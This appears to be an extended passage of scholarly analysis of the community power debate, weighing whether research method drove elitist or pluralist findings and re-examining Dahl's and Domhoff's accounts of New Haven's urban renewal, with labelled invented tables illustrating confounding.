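In this invented example, a gap of 40 percentage points between the methods produces a gap of 24 points between the disciplines. Comparing researchers who use the same method would test whether the method alone explains the gap between disciplines. If it does, sociologists and political scientists in that comparison should find elites equally often. If the sociologists still find them more often, something besides the method affects the findings, such as the questions they ask, the towns they choose or their politics.

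Atlanta shows why it is worth testing whether the method determines the finding. Hunter, a sociologist, and Jennings, a political scientist, both collected nominations there and got much the same names, but they drew different conclusions. Jennings also studied issue areas, but it is still hard to say that the nominations determined the conclusion.

### Different towns

Nobody assigned methods to cities at random, so differences between the cities may explain the association. The next table uses invented figures for 60 studies, each of one town, to show how many found concentrated power.

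| Kind of town | Reputational studies | Decisional studies |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant industry | 20 of 25 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Mixed economy | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| All towns | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

In the bottom row, reputational studies find concentrated power more than twice as often as studies using the other method. But within each kind of town, the two methods give identical results. The whole difference arises because the reputational researchers mostly studied towns with one dominant industry.

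The choice of place could easily have affected the findings. A researcher who wants to reconstruct contested decisions needs a place that has had some, and will avoid a town where everyone defers to the mill owner. Another researcher may choose such a town because the mill owner seems to run it. Small places may also have similar power structures, whoever studies them. Given and Mitchell cite studies of small rural communities by Presthus, by Vidich and Bensman, and by Bohlen, all of which reported that a small coalition of influentials controlled many areas of community life.

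Comparing several methods in one city avoids this problem, and in Syracuse the methods still identified different people. That supports Walton only in part, because researchers who name different leaders can still agree that there are few of them. Researchers can also disagree about whether the leaders work together, even when they name the same ones.

### Different definitions and doubtful codings

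Some of the association may have come from what researchers counted as an elite. Asking for a city's general leaders produces a single list, while studying schools, renewal and nominations separately produces three. Rice reports Blankenship's account of how each side explained the other's results. Pluralists said that their opponents had talked mostly to businessmen, or had looked only at activities that traditionally concerned the social and economic elite. Their opponents answered that a researcher who looks for processes instead of structures will naturally find no structures.

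Kenneth Prewitt and Alan Stone, whom Rice also cites, held a view close to Presthus's. They thought both approaches had shown a small group of people making policy in American cities. If the two sides differed mainly in their labels, it would be a mistake to credit the method with a large effect. But their view leaves open whether the same group leads on every issue, which is how Walton distinguishes pyramidal structures from coalitional ones.

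Anyone recoding old studies has to make that distinction from another researcher's written account, and the best-known cases are hard to code. One coder could reasonably call Hunter's overlapping crowds in Atlanta pyramidal and another coalitional. The right code for New Haven depends on the year, because Dahl found that the pattern changed under Mayor Lee.

Coding errors could create the association between method and finding if they depended on the method. A coder who reads about "top leaders" chosen by a panel may classify the city's power structure as a pyramid, even if the researcher never asked whether those leaders acted together. To guard against this, one person could remove the description of the method from each study before another classified its findings. Random errors would weaken the association. If coders misclassified one study in ten, whatever its method, a true difference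 of 70 against 30 per cent would shrink to 66 against 34. Michael Nelson published an article on the validity of such secondary analyses in 1974.

There are also fewer independent cases than communities. Walton's 33 studies covered 55 communities, and a team that studied several communities applied the same definitions and habits to each. Treating Agger, Goldrich and Swanson's four communities as four independent results, for example, would count one research procedure four times.

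### Did the association survive?

Larger collections were difficult to assemble because most of the literature did not describe whole power structures. Given and Mitchell cite Danzger's count of more than 559 studies. By about 1970 over 600 items had been published, but only about eighty systematically tried to describe the overall power structure of a particular community. The rest included critiques, reviews and studies of narrower questions.

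The most ambitious collection is Claire Gilbert's *Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964*, whose archived data (2008 version) cover 166 communities. For each, she coded how the researchers had collected their data, what model of power they had used, how many issues they had examined and how easily someone else could repeat the study. She also recorded facts about the researchers, including where they had studied and why they had undertaken the research, and about each community's population, growth, incomes, racial composition, electoral system and dominant party.

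This allows researchers to compare methods within similar places, as in the invented table, but they soon have too few cases. Dividing 166 communities by three methods, three sizes of city, two kinds of local government and two periods produces 36 groups, which average fewer than five communities each.

Terry Clark and three colleagues addressed Walton's argument in 1968. They considered community structure alongside discipline and method, and argued that the findings could not be fully explained by the sociology of knowledge, which studies how researchers' social circumstances affect their conclusions. James Curtis and John Petras returned to the subject in 1970 and again found an association between method and result.

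The association therefore held beyond Walton's 33 studies, but nobody had shown that the method caused the finding. Recoding more studies could not settle this, because in almost all of them the same person had chosen the town, the method and the definition of power. The evidence shows that a researcher's method predicts the result better than chance, but not that the method "tends to determine" it.

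### The same questions in 51 cities

Differences between studies might come from differences in method, and one remedy is to use the same method everywhere. Rice describes two such proposals. A. M. Rose wanted to rank communities along a continuum from elitist to pluralist, and William Schultze wanted researchers to standardise their terms and the way they selected issues. Clark had done much of this in a study of 51 American cities, published in 1968.

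The archived data, Clark's *Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* (2008 version), come from cities of 50,000 to 750,000 inhabitants in 22 states. They include Atlanta and Seattle, along with much less studied places such as Tyler, Texas, and Duluth, Minnesota, but not New Haven or Syracuse. The lower population limit excludes small towns of the kind described by Presthus and by Vidich and Bensman.

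In each city, interviewers spoke to eight prominent people, including the mayor, the president of the Chamber of Commerce, a labour leader, a leading newspaper editor or publisher, the chairmen of both political parties and the president of the largest bank. They held about 400 interviews in total. Dahl and his assistants had interviewed fifty participants in New Haven. At fifty per city, Clark's study would have required 2,550 interviews.

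The informants answered questions about urban renewal, mayoral elections, air pollution control and anti-poverty programmes, as well as race relations, health, education and economic development. To reconstruct a decision, the interviewer asked who had initiated action, who had supported or opposed it, and whose views had prevailed. The questions resemble those of the decisional method, but the evidence is short accounts by eight people instead of a detailed history from documents and participants.

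### Counting the actors

Clark used the answers to measure how decentralised decision-making was. He regarded a city as more decentralised if more people and organisations took part in its decisions, and if fewer of the same ones took part in several issue areas. A simple measure that reflects both ideas is:

decentralisation = (number of different actors across all issue areas) ÷ (number of issue areas)

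Suppose three cities each decide four issues, and five people take part in every decision.

| City | Who takes part | Different actors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same five people on all four issues | 5 | 1.25 |
| B | Five different people on each issue | 20 | 5 |
| C | The mayor on every issue, with four different people each time | 17 | 4.25 |

The measure separates A from B, which is the distinction elite theorists and pluralists disagreed about, but it does much worse with C. If the mayor gets his way on all four issues while the other 16 people only attend meetings, power is more concentrated in C than in A, but C's score is close to B's. Dahl's picture of New Haven under Lee partly resembles C.

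The score also leaves out informants' answers about who prevailed. In Alderford's bypass dispute, informants might name Joan Pike, Helen Brandt and the county engineer. The count would still be three actors if Brandt had won instead of Pike.

Even the number of powerful actors counted in a city depends on the rule for including them. If eight informants name the same five actors and each adds one name that nobody else mentions, the researcher counts 13. Requiring at least two mentions reduces the count to five. A fixed rule makes cities comparable only if informants everywhere are equally knowledgeable and talkative. In a large city with many organisations, informants may name more people even when a few people make the decisions.

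### A result that went the wrong way

Clark asked how the structure of decision-making affected what a city did. Aiken and Alford (1968), in *Community Structure and Mobilization*, outline his hypothesis. If power is dispersed, the different sectors of a community coordinate poorly, so the city should produce less unless it has "integrative mechanisms" to bring them together. Clark therefore expected decentralised cities to spend less, but he found that they spent more, both in their general budgets and on urban renewal.

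The result makes sense if many groups can each get something. A city with an active teachers' union, a hospital board and a parks association may spend more because the council satisfies all of them in one budget. The hypothesis fits better when a single opponent can stop a project, because each additional participant could then veto it. So the effect of decentralisation may depend on the kind of decision.

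But the spending may also explain the number of actors. An urban renewal programme involves an agency, a citizens' committee, contractors, lawyers and residents who do not want to move, so informants in a city with a large programme will have more participants to name than informants in a city without one. Because urban renewal was both one of the issue areas in the interviews and one of the outcomes, part of the association could result from the study's design. A safer test would calculate the index from the other issue areas, or count the actors several years before the spending.

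Clark found that cities with "reformed" institutions (a city manager, nonpartisan elections and council members elected by the whole city) were much more centralised. He also counted these institutions among the mechanisms that help a decentralised city to coordinate. Aiken and Alford object that the same institutions cannot logically do both. This goes too far, because a professional city manager could reduce the number of people involved in decisions and also help those who remain to work together. But their objection does show that the two effects are hard to separate. Clark would have needed enough decentralised cities with reformed governments to separate them, and his own correlation suggests that such cities were uncommon.

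Lyon's graduate thesis, *Community structure and leadership structure*, used 39 communities to partly repeat a 1971 analysis by Clark and a 1972 analysis by Grimes, Bonjean and Lineberry. Larger places again had more decentralised leadership, but the thesis concludes that population and other demographic facts did not predict leadership very well. The best predictor was an index of reformed government, which was consistently associated with less decentralised leadership. This agrees with Clark's later finding about reform but does not test his result on spending.

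### Other evidence on power and spending

Researchers in the older debate had paid little attention to whether it mattered who governed. Aiken and Alford complain that neither side had systematically measured what cities did, because researchers assumed that people with power got things done. The few comparisons available in 1968 did not agree.

Amos Hawley found that cities with a smaller share of managers, officials and proprietors in their population did more urban renewal. He took a small share as a sign that power was concentrated. This is an indirect indicator, since a factory city may have few managers per worker and also more housing that planners want to clear. Robert Lineberry and Edmund Fowler found that cities with reformed governments taxed and spent less. If such cities are more centralised, this result agrees with Clark's.

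Robert Crain and Donald Rosenthal found that where residents had high socioeconomic status, there was more controversy, power was less centralised and the local government tended towards immobility. This supports the idea that centralised cities do more, although Aiken and Alford also cite Crain and Rosenthal as evidence against it. Crain and Rosenthal studied fluoridation, school desegregation, bond votes and other matters on which opponents can often block a proposal, so their findings may be compatible with Clark's findings about budgets.

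Michael Aiken's *Community Power and Community Mobilization* asks whether concentrated power helps or hinders a community in taking action. Aiken used existing case studies to classify 31 communities as pyramidal, factional, coalitional or amorphous, then compared the types with the federal money each community had obtained for poverty programmes, urban renewal and low-rent housing. Communities with more dispersed power tended to obtain more money, though Aiken and Alford put the correlations at only 0.16 to 0.43. Squared, these correlations mean that the type of power structure accounted for 3 to 18 per cent of the variation in the outcomes. With 31 cases, a correlation below about 0.35 could easily arise by chance.

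Aiken took his types from existing studies, so his comparison has the problem Walton had raised. If a community counted as pyramidal partly because someone had used the reputational method there, the correlation with federal money reflects differences in method as well as differences between cities. The ordering of the types is also questionable, because a town with no lasting pattern of leadership may have dispersed power or may have nobody who can get anything done.

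Still, Aiken's case studies and Clark's interviews both link dispersed power with more urban renewal, even though they are different kinds of evidence. Neither the wording of Clark's questionnaire nor the methods of the older studies can easily explain this agreement. The size and age of the cities might explain it, because large, old cities are likely to have more organisations and more buildings in poor repair.

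### What standardisation gained and lost

Clark's design lets a researcher compare two cities' scores without worrying that a sociologist studied one and a political scientist the other. It is much less useful for deciding whether an elite rules either city. If the questions lead informants everywhere to name too many participants, all 51 cities will look more pluralist than they are. This error would not change the ranking as long as it was about the same size in every city.

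The design also draws on the other two methods. Clark chose informants by the posts they held, as a positional researcher would, and relied on their opinions of who had taken part and prevailed, as in a reputational study. Asking about particular issues is better than asking who runs the town, because the bank president or the mayor may have seen the events in question. But an informant who was not involved in the decision on air pollution could only repeat what others had said or guess from general reputations. Researchers can correct such answers only by checking the records.

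Using the same posts in every city keeps the panel comparable, but it also repeats any gap in the panel in all 51 cities. The posts that Clark lists do not include the head of a civil rights or neighbourhood organisation, although race relations and anti-poverty programmes were among the subjects. If mayors and bankers overlooked Black leaders, as Hunter thought his white informants had, the scores could leave out those leaders in every city. The error would probably be largest in cities with large Black populations.

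Researchers who studied still larger samples had to give up direct evidence about power. Aiken and Alford took all 676 American cities with more than 25,000 people in 1960 and compared how much federal money per resident each had obtained for poverty programmes by the end of June 1966. Cities with needier and more diverse populations and with unreformed governments had obtained more. Larger and older cities had also obtained more, even after allowing for the other factors.

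Aiken and Alford explained this by the number of "centres of power" in a city, meaning groups or coalitions that usually act together, and by the relationships between them. Ten centres can form 45 pairs. If 35 of those pairs have worked together before, people who want a new programme will know better whom to approach and whom to avoid than if only 15 have. This is a plausible account of how dispersed power could help a city to act, but Aiken and Alford used the city's size and age as crude substitutes for counts of the centres and relationships. A large city might also get more money because it employs more people who know how to apply for it.

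Between these extremes, survey organisations tried to learn more about each city without giving up large samples. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago maintained a Permanent Community Sample of cities with at least 50,000 people, chosen by probability methods. It had interviewers in every city and kept in touch with local observers, mostly social scientists and newspaper reporters. *Community Organization Efforts, Political and Institutional Change and the Diffusion of Change* (Vanecko, 1970) describes the same organisation's evaluation of local anti-poverty agencies. Its researchers analysed 50 cities first and planned to test the findings on another 50. A similar second sample would have helped Clark, who had changed his mind about decentralisation after seeing the results and needed new cities to test his revised explanation.

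## New Haven's urban renewal re-examined from the archives

Elite theorists found urban renewal the hardest part of Dahl's book to accept. Business leaders have an obvious interest in rebuilding a downtown, yet Dahl found that they had not taken the lead in New Haven. In his account, the programme was at a standstill when Richard Lee became mayor in 1954. Most business leaders had originally opposed Lee, and he had to coax, bargain with and threaten the business community to get its support.

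In the 1970s Domhoff re-examined New Haven's urban renewal by reading the records of the Chamber of Commerce, the City Plan Commission and the Redevelopment Agency, and by interviewing planners and officials. He also used the transcripts of Dahl's interviews from the late 1950s, with Dahl's permission. Domhoff published the results as *Who Really Rules?* in 1978 and later extended them online, using papers of Lee and his development administrator, Edward Logue, that became available at Yale in the 1990s. He concluded that Lee had carried out a programme that business leaders and Yale University already wanted.

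### Plans of the 1940s

In 1941 the City Plan Commission, whose chairman was a telephone company executive, hired Maurice Rotival, a French planner who taught at Yale. Three people close to Rotival's study told Domhoff they remembered leaders of the Chamber of Commerce taking a great interest in it. He found no sign of interest from any other group in the commission's minutes. In 1943 Rotival proposed institutional uses for Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood between the university and its medical school. A year later the architect Douglas Orr, whose clients included Yale, the hospital and the telephone company, argued that the land was too valuable for low-rent housing. He wanted to divide it among the business district, highways, professional offices, and housing for graduate students and professional people.

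Domhoff writes that what Orr planned is exactly what eventually happened. He is broadly right, since the area got a highway, a telephone company headquarters, a hospital extension and apartments. But the resemblance does not show that Orr or his clients made the city follow the plan. Cleared land beside a hospital, a university and a shopping district has few obvious uses, and a planner without business clients might have suggested the same ones.

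Dahl knew about the early planning but gave it little weight, because nothing came of it for ten years. He attributed the delay to the expense, the lack of a political process for agreeing on a strategy, and officials who saw more to lose than to gain. Domhoff accepts only the expense as a reason. He argues that the city also had to wait for army engineers to finish deepening the harbour, which they did in 1948, and for the state to choose the route of a new turnpike. Yale was not yet pushing for renewal either. When the commission asked about its growth plans in 1941, the university replied that it had none.

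The federal Housing Act of 1949 offered cities money to clear slums. In July 1950 the Chamber wrote to the mayor, urging him to set up an independent redevelopment agency. The aldermen created one soon afterward, and the Chamber's newsletter claimed credit merely because of the timing. Lee told Dahl that a political scientist and an alderman had drafted the measure in Lee's office at Yale, where he ran the news bureau. Both accounts may be true, and Domhoff thinks it futile to trace the initiative to one individual. But the letter is good evidence that business leaders wanted renewal more than three years before Lee took office.

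### Yale as the buyer

In January 1950 a Yale committee published *Yale and Her Needs*, a ten-year growth programme that called for $80 million in gifts, including $20 million for new buildings, and for more housing for medical and other professional students. Prescott Bush, a Wall Street banker and Yale trustee, chaired the committee. In 1951 Rotival proposed Oak Street as the first renewal project, and that October the Redevelopment Agency discussed it with senior Yale officials, two years before Lee was elected mayor.

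Yale's interest was essential because a city could not apply for federal help unless it could name a private buyer for the cleared land. Yale's president, A. Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that Lee and Logue had testified "again and again" that the Oak Street project "would have died aborning" if Yale had not been willing to bid. Griswold described Yale's motive as enlightened self-interest, since the university was short of housing.

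Domhoff calls this a smoking gun in Dahl's own data. It counts heavily against Dahl's picture of Yale as marginal to city affairs, but it is weaker evidence that Yale directed the programme. Griswold was repeating what Lee and Logue had said in public, and all three had reason to stress Yale's helpfulness, because many residents resented its exemption from property tax. Yale also proved replaceable when the city auctioned the land in 1957. Private developers outbid the university, which stopped at $1,150,000, only $100,000 below the developers' limit. But the project already had federal approval by then, and Yale's offer may have been indispensable when the city applied for it.

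The two sides also disagree about why the city held an auction. Wolfinger wrote that Lee insisted on open bidding because voters might see a direct sale to Yale as a giveaway. Domhoff thinks that rival developers complained to federal housing officials, who then pressured the mayor. Lee confirmed the pressure in an interview with Domhoff. Yale lost the auction, but six months later Griswold told Dahl that he was not sorry and that Yale had "won two-thirds of the battle", because somebody would build the apartments.

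Domhoff treats this as an example of powerful institutions getting what they want even when they lose a particular decision. He has a point if Yale mainly wanted housing near the campus, whoever built it. But people often play down their defeats, and by Domhoff's own account the affair had angered Yale officials. If defeats also count as signs of power, Dahl's complaint about untestable theories applies.

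### A senator and a change in the law

Prescott Bush won a Senate seat in 1952 and joined the committee that oversaw urban renewal. He co-sponsored a 1954 law that made the programme more attractive to real estate interests. According to Domhoff, no city got a federally funded project past the planning stage before that law. New Haven also had to wait for Connecticut's highest court to rule that redevelopment was constitutional, and for the state to pay for the Oak Street Connector, a highway that state officials thought the traffic did not justify.

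These obstacles disappeared around the time Lee took office, so comparing the years before and after his election cannot show how much he contributed. However, the 1954 law applied to every city, so it cannot explain why New Haven did so much more than others. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident in federal grants. The next highest cities, Newark and Boston, had received $453 and $409.

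Dahl attributed New Haven's success in Washington to the skill of Lee and his staff, while Domhoff attributes it almost entirely to Yale and Bush. Domhoff points out that Connecticut received $175 per resident, more than any other state. Even without New Haven, it received $132, second only to Alaska and well above Massachusetts ($110) and New York ($70). This suggests that something besides Lee was helping Connecticut's cities, but not necessarily Bush, because the figures include about a decade of grants made after his ten years on the committee. A statewide influence also can't explain why New Haven received almost eight times as much per resident as the rest of Connecticut, although the rest includes suburbs and villages with few slums to clear.

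An interview with Ralph Taylor, who directed redevelopment under Logue, supports both readings. Taylor told Dahl that the plan for Church Street, the main downtown street, was a "perversion" of the federal rules, and that "we had to put pressure on Bush, who was most helpful". When Bush came to town for Yale meetings, Lee and Logue took him to lunch at Mory's, a Yale club, and their staff produced publications just for him. Dahl said he did not understand why Bush had helped, so he had evidently missed the connection with Yale's growth plans. Yet Taylor was describing city officials working hard to win over a senator, which one would also expect under a resourceful mayor. Bush was a Republican, but he and Lee jointly announced the federal money for Oak Street a week before the 1955 election, which Lee won by 20,000 votes.

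### Lunch at the Lawn Club

The best evidence about business leaders comes from the Chamber's minutes for November 1953. A week after Lee's first victory, the Chamber's leaders decided to explain the renewal programme to him and urge him to act. Five of them met him for lunch at the New Haven Lawn Club on November 19. Lee said he was "in entire agreement", and they promised to do anything possible to get "a steam shovel starting work". A Chamber leader later told Dahl that once the city had approved the plan, "Mayor Lee took the ball and has been throwing it ever since".

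The minutes, which were not written to support a side in the debate over pluralism, contradict Dahl's claim that Lee had to push business leaders into renewal. But Domhoff acknowledges that they do not prove the Chamber caused the programme. The lunch also does not meet Dahl's requirement that preferences conflict, because Lee and the Chamber agreed. Lee had worked for the Chamber from 1939 to 1942 and then for Yale, and Domhoff thinks that as mayor he was "carrying water" for both. Lee may equally have wanted renewal for himself, since it made him nationally known. The Chamber's leaders also explained their programme to him after the election, which they would hardly have needed to do if the Chamber had chosen him as its agent.

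Lee and the Chamber did disagree over the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents meant to support renewal. Lee had promised to appoint it within sixty days but took nearly a year. He told Dahl that he had struggled to find a chairman and that one leading industrialist had called the project "so ethereal as to be doomed". Domhoff found that this man was in his seventies and barely active in business, and that another candidate had recently had a heart attack. Logue told Dahl that the Chamber was "very anxious" to start a commission of its own. Eugene Rostow, a Yale law professor who advised Lee, said that Lee's circle had deliberately kept the Chamber from taking over. They wanted the commission to include labour leaders and to cover schools, and some Chamber leaders objected to covering schools.

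Domhoff argues convincingly that business leaders were too eager for Mayor Lee's liking, not too reluctant. But the episode also supports Dahl's view, because Lee and the Chamber wanted different things and Lee largely got his way. Even so, 10 of the commission's 18 original members belonged to the Chamber.

### Twenty-seven times as many, but only a tenth

Dahl found that notables were 27 times as common among the participants in urban renewal as chance would predict, particularly because of the commission. They still made up only 10 per cent of participants. Together, these figures show how small a share chance would have produced:

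share expected by chance = 10 per cent ÷ 27 = about 0.37 per cent

If there were 400 participants, 40 would be notables, although chance would predict only one or two. Someone interested in access would stress that a notable was far more likely to take part than another resident, while Dahl stressed that notables were heavily outnumbered.

Neither figure is much evidence of who had control, because Dahl and Domhoff agree that the commission was passive. Dahl thought it was a rubber stamp for the mayor. Domhoff answers that business leaders had already settled the questions they cared about, so the commission had nothing important left to initiate. At the Lawn Club lunch, Lee had told the Chamber's leaders that the commission's chief purpose would be public relations.

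### The bank's conditions

The Church Street project was much larger than Oak Street, with a federal grant of $13.3 million and a loan of $25.8 million. Dahl wrote that after months of discussion and preliminary planning, Logue sat down late one night and drew its boundaries on a map. Logue had told Dahl about an earlier meeting at which six people from the First New Haven National Bank said they were interested "only if we did it right". Grabino, the Redevelopment Agency lawyer, told one of Dahl's assistants that Lee and Logue had first brought a modest plan, and that the bank offered its support if they turned it into "a really big thing". Grabino also said that the city let the bank buy its land, although city policy was to lease land in the project.

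This is the most damaging of Domhoff's findings because Dahl had the evidence in his own files. The bank had some power by Dahl's definition, since the city would probably have proposed something smaller without its intervention. But Domhoff goes too far in calling the bank's conditions "marching orders". The two sides were bargaining, and each needed the other. Logue replied with conditions of his own, including strong business support for Lee, and a bigger project suited an ambitious mayor.

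Private institutions also rescued the project after Dahl's study had ended. In 1962, when the developer withdrew, Lee asked Yale for a $4.5 million loan. During the negotiations he met a Yale trustee who was also a director of Macy's, and this contact led Macy's to open a store in New Haven.

### When to start the clock

Domhoff argues that Dahl began his study too late, in 1957. By then Mayor Lee and his appointees were running almost the whole programme, so a researcher who watched them at work would naturally conclude that officials were in charge. An account that starts in 1941 gives business leaders a much larger part.

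*A Remedy on Paper* (Fenster 1998) describes a still earlier attempt to replan New Haven, begun in 1907, in which elites again look weak. George Dudley Seymour, a prominent patent attorney, led the attempt, which was part of a national movement of professional and economic elites. A well-known architect and a leading planner produced a report in 1910, and the city created its planning commission in 1913. The commission achieved so little that Seymour resigned in 1924. Earlier scholars had blamed a lack of public and political support, or thought that existing law and social norms already coordinated land use well enough. Fenster adds that legal doctrine strictly limited a city's power to take or regulate private property, and that New Haven's administration was too weak to carry out a comprehensive plan within those limits.

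Members of New Haven's elite wanted to replan the city for more than forty years before it happened. The delay supports Dahl's view that having resources and a plan is not enough. It also shows how much renewal depended on later changes in law and federal funding, which neither Lee nor the Chamber could make alone.

Without a rule for choosing the starting date, a researcher will choose it with hindsight. One possibility is to start when somebody first proposed the policy that the city eventually adopted, and to follow the competing proposals from the same period too. A researcher who traces only the successful plan backwards will always find an earlier proposal that looks far-sighted.

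### Interviews with the winners

Dahl's main informants on renewal were Lee and Logue, who had strong reasons to emphasise their own part. Lee hoped to run for governor or senator, and mailed hundreds of copies of favourable magazine articles to potential supporters. He told Dahl that redevelopment had begun "in February of '55" and that his team had started from scratch, although the Redevelopment Agency had been talking to Yale since 1951. Domhoff adds that even a consensus among informants can be wrong, because years of publicity may have changed what they remember. He concludes that researchers can rarely use the decisional method until internal documents become available.

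Documentary evidence is also biased toward groups that kept records. The Chamber kept minutes and published a newsletter, whereas the tenants of Oak Street are much less likely to have left such records. Stone and Whelan warn that much of local politics rests on tacit understandings that formal sources barely document. Domhoff himself relied on planners' memories when he asked them in the 1970s about conversations from 1941. His evidence is strongest where records from the time agree with testimony from people who had no interest in flattering business. The evidence of the Chamber's eagerness meets that standard, because it appears in both the minutes and Dahl's interviews with Logue and Rostow.

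Domhoff's other general charge is that Dahl mistook visible activity for control. Lee and Logue negotiated, filed applications and dealt with angry shopkeepers, but in his view the bank, Yale and Bush set the limits and controlled the resources. *Democracy's Power Structure*, the review in *The New Leader*, similarly called Dahl's book more a study of municipal government and its formal machinery than a full analysis of power.

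### The pluralists' answers

Dahl reviewed Domhoff's book in 1979, and Polsby replied to it in the 1980 edition of *Community Power and Political Theory*. Domhoff's account of the exchange is hostile and mostly concerns the charge that he had left Jewish and Italian-American businessmen off his lists, so it is a poor guide to what Dahl and Polsby thought of the Chamber's minutes. Domhoff also complains that Douglas Rae, in *City* (2003), deplores what renewal did to the poor but still thinks Dahl understood how it happened. Those two views are consistent, since a policy can harm poor people even if business leaders didn't impose it.

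Dahl gave a strong answer in his own book, where he wrote that the economic notables could neither agree on a renewal programme nor put one through, "even under a Republican mayor anxious to retain their support". Domhoff can attribute much of the delay to a lack of money and the need for decisions in Washington and Hartford, the state capital. But if business leaders could not act until others had made those decisions, their power over the city was limited.

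An extract from the historian Lizabeth Cohen's *Saving America's Cities* (2019), published by Literary Hub, also supports Dahl. Cohen doubts that a coalition of business and civic leaders drove renewal in New Haven. The city lacked the large corporate headquarters that had helped organise rebuilding in Pittsburgh. In 1957 Lee and Logue flew two planeloads of local leaders to Pittsburgh to see how it was done. Logue later said that he and Lee "could never find standup businessmen in New Haven". Jeanne Lowe, who studied renewal in several cities, found that City Hall had stimulated almost everything of consequence.

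Logue is the sort of witness Domhoff distrusts, and Cohen repeats Lee's story about the "ethereal" project without the details about the elderly industrialist. Lowe's judgement is harder to dismiss because she could compare New Haven with other places. Domhoff concedes that local business leaders could not get owners and shopkeepers to cooperate, and that most of these leaders ended up "sitting on the sidelines" while Lee's staff and Bush dealt with Washington. Dahl was largely right about who did the work, though he was wrong about business leaders' interest in renewal. They could well have been keen on it in 1953 and not much help with it in 1957.

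### Who ruled and who governed

Domhoff concludes that the bank and Yale "ruled" in New Haven, while Lee and Logue "governed". Some of his disagreement with Dahl is factual, and the archives have settled several of those points in his favour. Business leaders wanted renewal before Lee acted on it as mayor, Yale was involved by 1951, and the bank pressed for a larger Church Street project.

A harder factual question is whether New Haven would have had such a large programme under another mayor. Researchers could compare the city with others in Connecticut, which had the same senator and laws. But New Haven had both Lee and Yale, so the comparison would not show how much each contributed.

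The rest of the argument depends on what counts as power, so no document can settle it. Suppose everyone agreed that the Chamber supplied the programme, that Lee liked it, and that he then spent years overcoming resistance to it. Dahl would credit Lee, who got officials, developers and property owners to do things they would not otherwise have done. Domhoff would credit the institutions whose needs defined the programme and which received the land. Stone and Whelan see an alliance between business leaders worried about downtown and politicians worried about the city's economy, of a kind that formed in many cities after the war. They quote Lee's boast that his side had "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven", including people who controlled wealth, represented banks or led unions. On that view, asking whether Lee or the business leaders were in charge overlooks how much they depended on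 each other.

Judging power by who benefited gives no simple answer either. The telephone company and the hospital got their sites, but the downtown revival the Chamber had wanted did not last. Business interests were also divided. According to *Richard Lee's Urban Renewal in New Haven*, a short history of the programme, redevelopment removed more than 2,200 businesses, almost 800 of them around Church Street. Some shopkeepers there first learned of the plan from the newspapers.

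According to the same history, almost 8,000 people lost their homes, most of them poor or from minorities. When a national commission on urban problems held a hearing in New Haven in 1967, it invited Lee and several experts to speak, but not Fred Harris, who led a parents' group in the Hill, one of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Cohen describes how Harris interrupted the hearing and eventually got a turn. He told the commission that residents wanted better housing and schools, and a say in planning them. Dahl could point to Lee's landslide in 1955 as a sign that voters in general approved of renewal, but neither he nor Domhoff says that the tenants of Oak Street had any direct part in the decision to clear it.

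## The political stakes of the debate and why it faded

The argument over who had planned Oak Street was also about whether elections gave New Haven's voters any control over policy. If Mayor Lee was only carrying out a programme that business leaders and Yale had already chosen, voters decided little when they re-elected him. But their votes limited what he could do if he led the programme himself and worried constantly about the next election.

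Domhoff thinks Hunter and Mills met resistance because most political scientists believed that elections, competing parties and free speech made it impossible for a business elite to dominate. In his later article on Mills, Domhoff accuses Dahl of turning a disagreement about American society into one about method. He notes that *The Concept of Power* criticises Hunter's study without naming Hunter or the book. But an objection to a method can be right whatever its motive, and Hunter's interviews could not show how far elections constrained Atlanta's leaders.

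### Who was the elitist?

Pluralists called Hunter and Mills elitists, but Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, applied the word to Dahl and other mainstream political scientists. By "elitist theory" he meant the view that most citizens know and care little about politics, so democracy depends on leaders who compete for their votes. Earlier democratic thinkers had valued participation because it made people better informed and more responsible. Walker thought his colleagues had replaced that ideal with stability and efficiency, and risked becoming "sophisticated apologists for the existing political order".

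Polsby had argued that researchers should not assume that citizens have grievances they don't express. Walker answered that violence had long kept many Black Americans out of politics, so their silence did not show that they were satisfied. Walker was right, because under Polsby's rule researchers would treat a town whose residents were too frightened to complain as contented.

Dahl credited voters with indirect influence because politicians anticipate their reactions, but Walker rightly pointed out that politicians anticipate the reactions of business leaders too. A researcher who counts this as influence for voters must also count it for business leaders. Walker cited Edward Banfield's judgement that Chicago's twenty or thirty richest men could destroy or capture the city's political machine if they acted together.

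Dahl (1966) replied to Walker in the same issue with *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"*. He said that Walker had invented a school of thought, and that any definition broad enough to cover its supposed members would also cover Lenin, Mills and Walker himself. One especially damning sentence about the role of citizens came from another critic of the "elitists". Dahl's main answer was that he had described low participation without recommending it. He considered American rates "deplorably low" and wanted much more participation, particularly among the groups that took part least.

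Dahl also tested one of Walker's speculations, that high rates of crime or suicide might accompany low turnout because frustrated people had no political outlet. Across the American states, suicide rates were slightly higher where turnout was higher, with a correlation of 0.24 for presidential elections. Mississippi had the lowest turnout and the second-lowest suicide rate. State averages cannot show how frustrated individuals behave, but Walker had offered no figures.

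Dahl's distinction between describing and recommending is sound, but he had not always kept to it. In *Polyarchy & Participation*, Krouse (1982) examines Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In that book, Dahl said he was not judging whether the American system was desirable, yet he called an active, legitimate group's high chance of being heard "no mean thing". He also suggested that greater political activity could weaken democratic government if it brought in people with authoritarian views. Krouse concludes that the critics were substantially correct about Dahl's early work.

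Von der Muhll (1977), in *Robert A. Dahl and the Study of Contemporary Democracy*, finds fault with both Dahl and Walker. He accepts Dahl's claim to favour more participation of some kinds, but not his claim that Walker's description had no foundation. He also criticises Walker for dismissing survey evidence that many non-voters held extreme views. Walker therefore misread Dahl's preferences, but he was right that Dahl's early theory gave little reason to favour more participation.

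### Neutral science and unfalsifiable elites

Petras (1970), in *Aseptic Neutrality*, went further than Walker and argued that Dahl's "value free" approach served to condone inequality. His strongest argument is that Dahl chose issues that public officials decide, which left out corporate decisions about jobs and investment. According to Petras, companies had been thinking of leaving New Haven, and the city designed urban renewal to keep them. If so, Dahl was wrong to credit the mayor with the initiative, because the mayor was responding to the companies.

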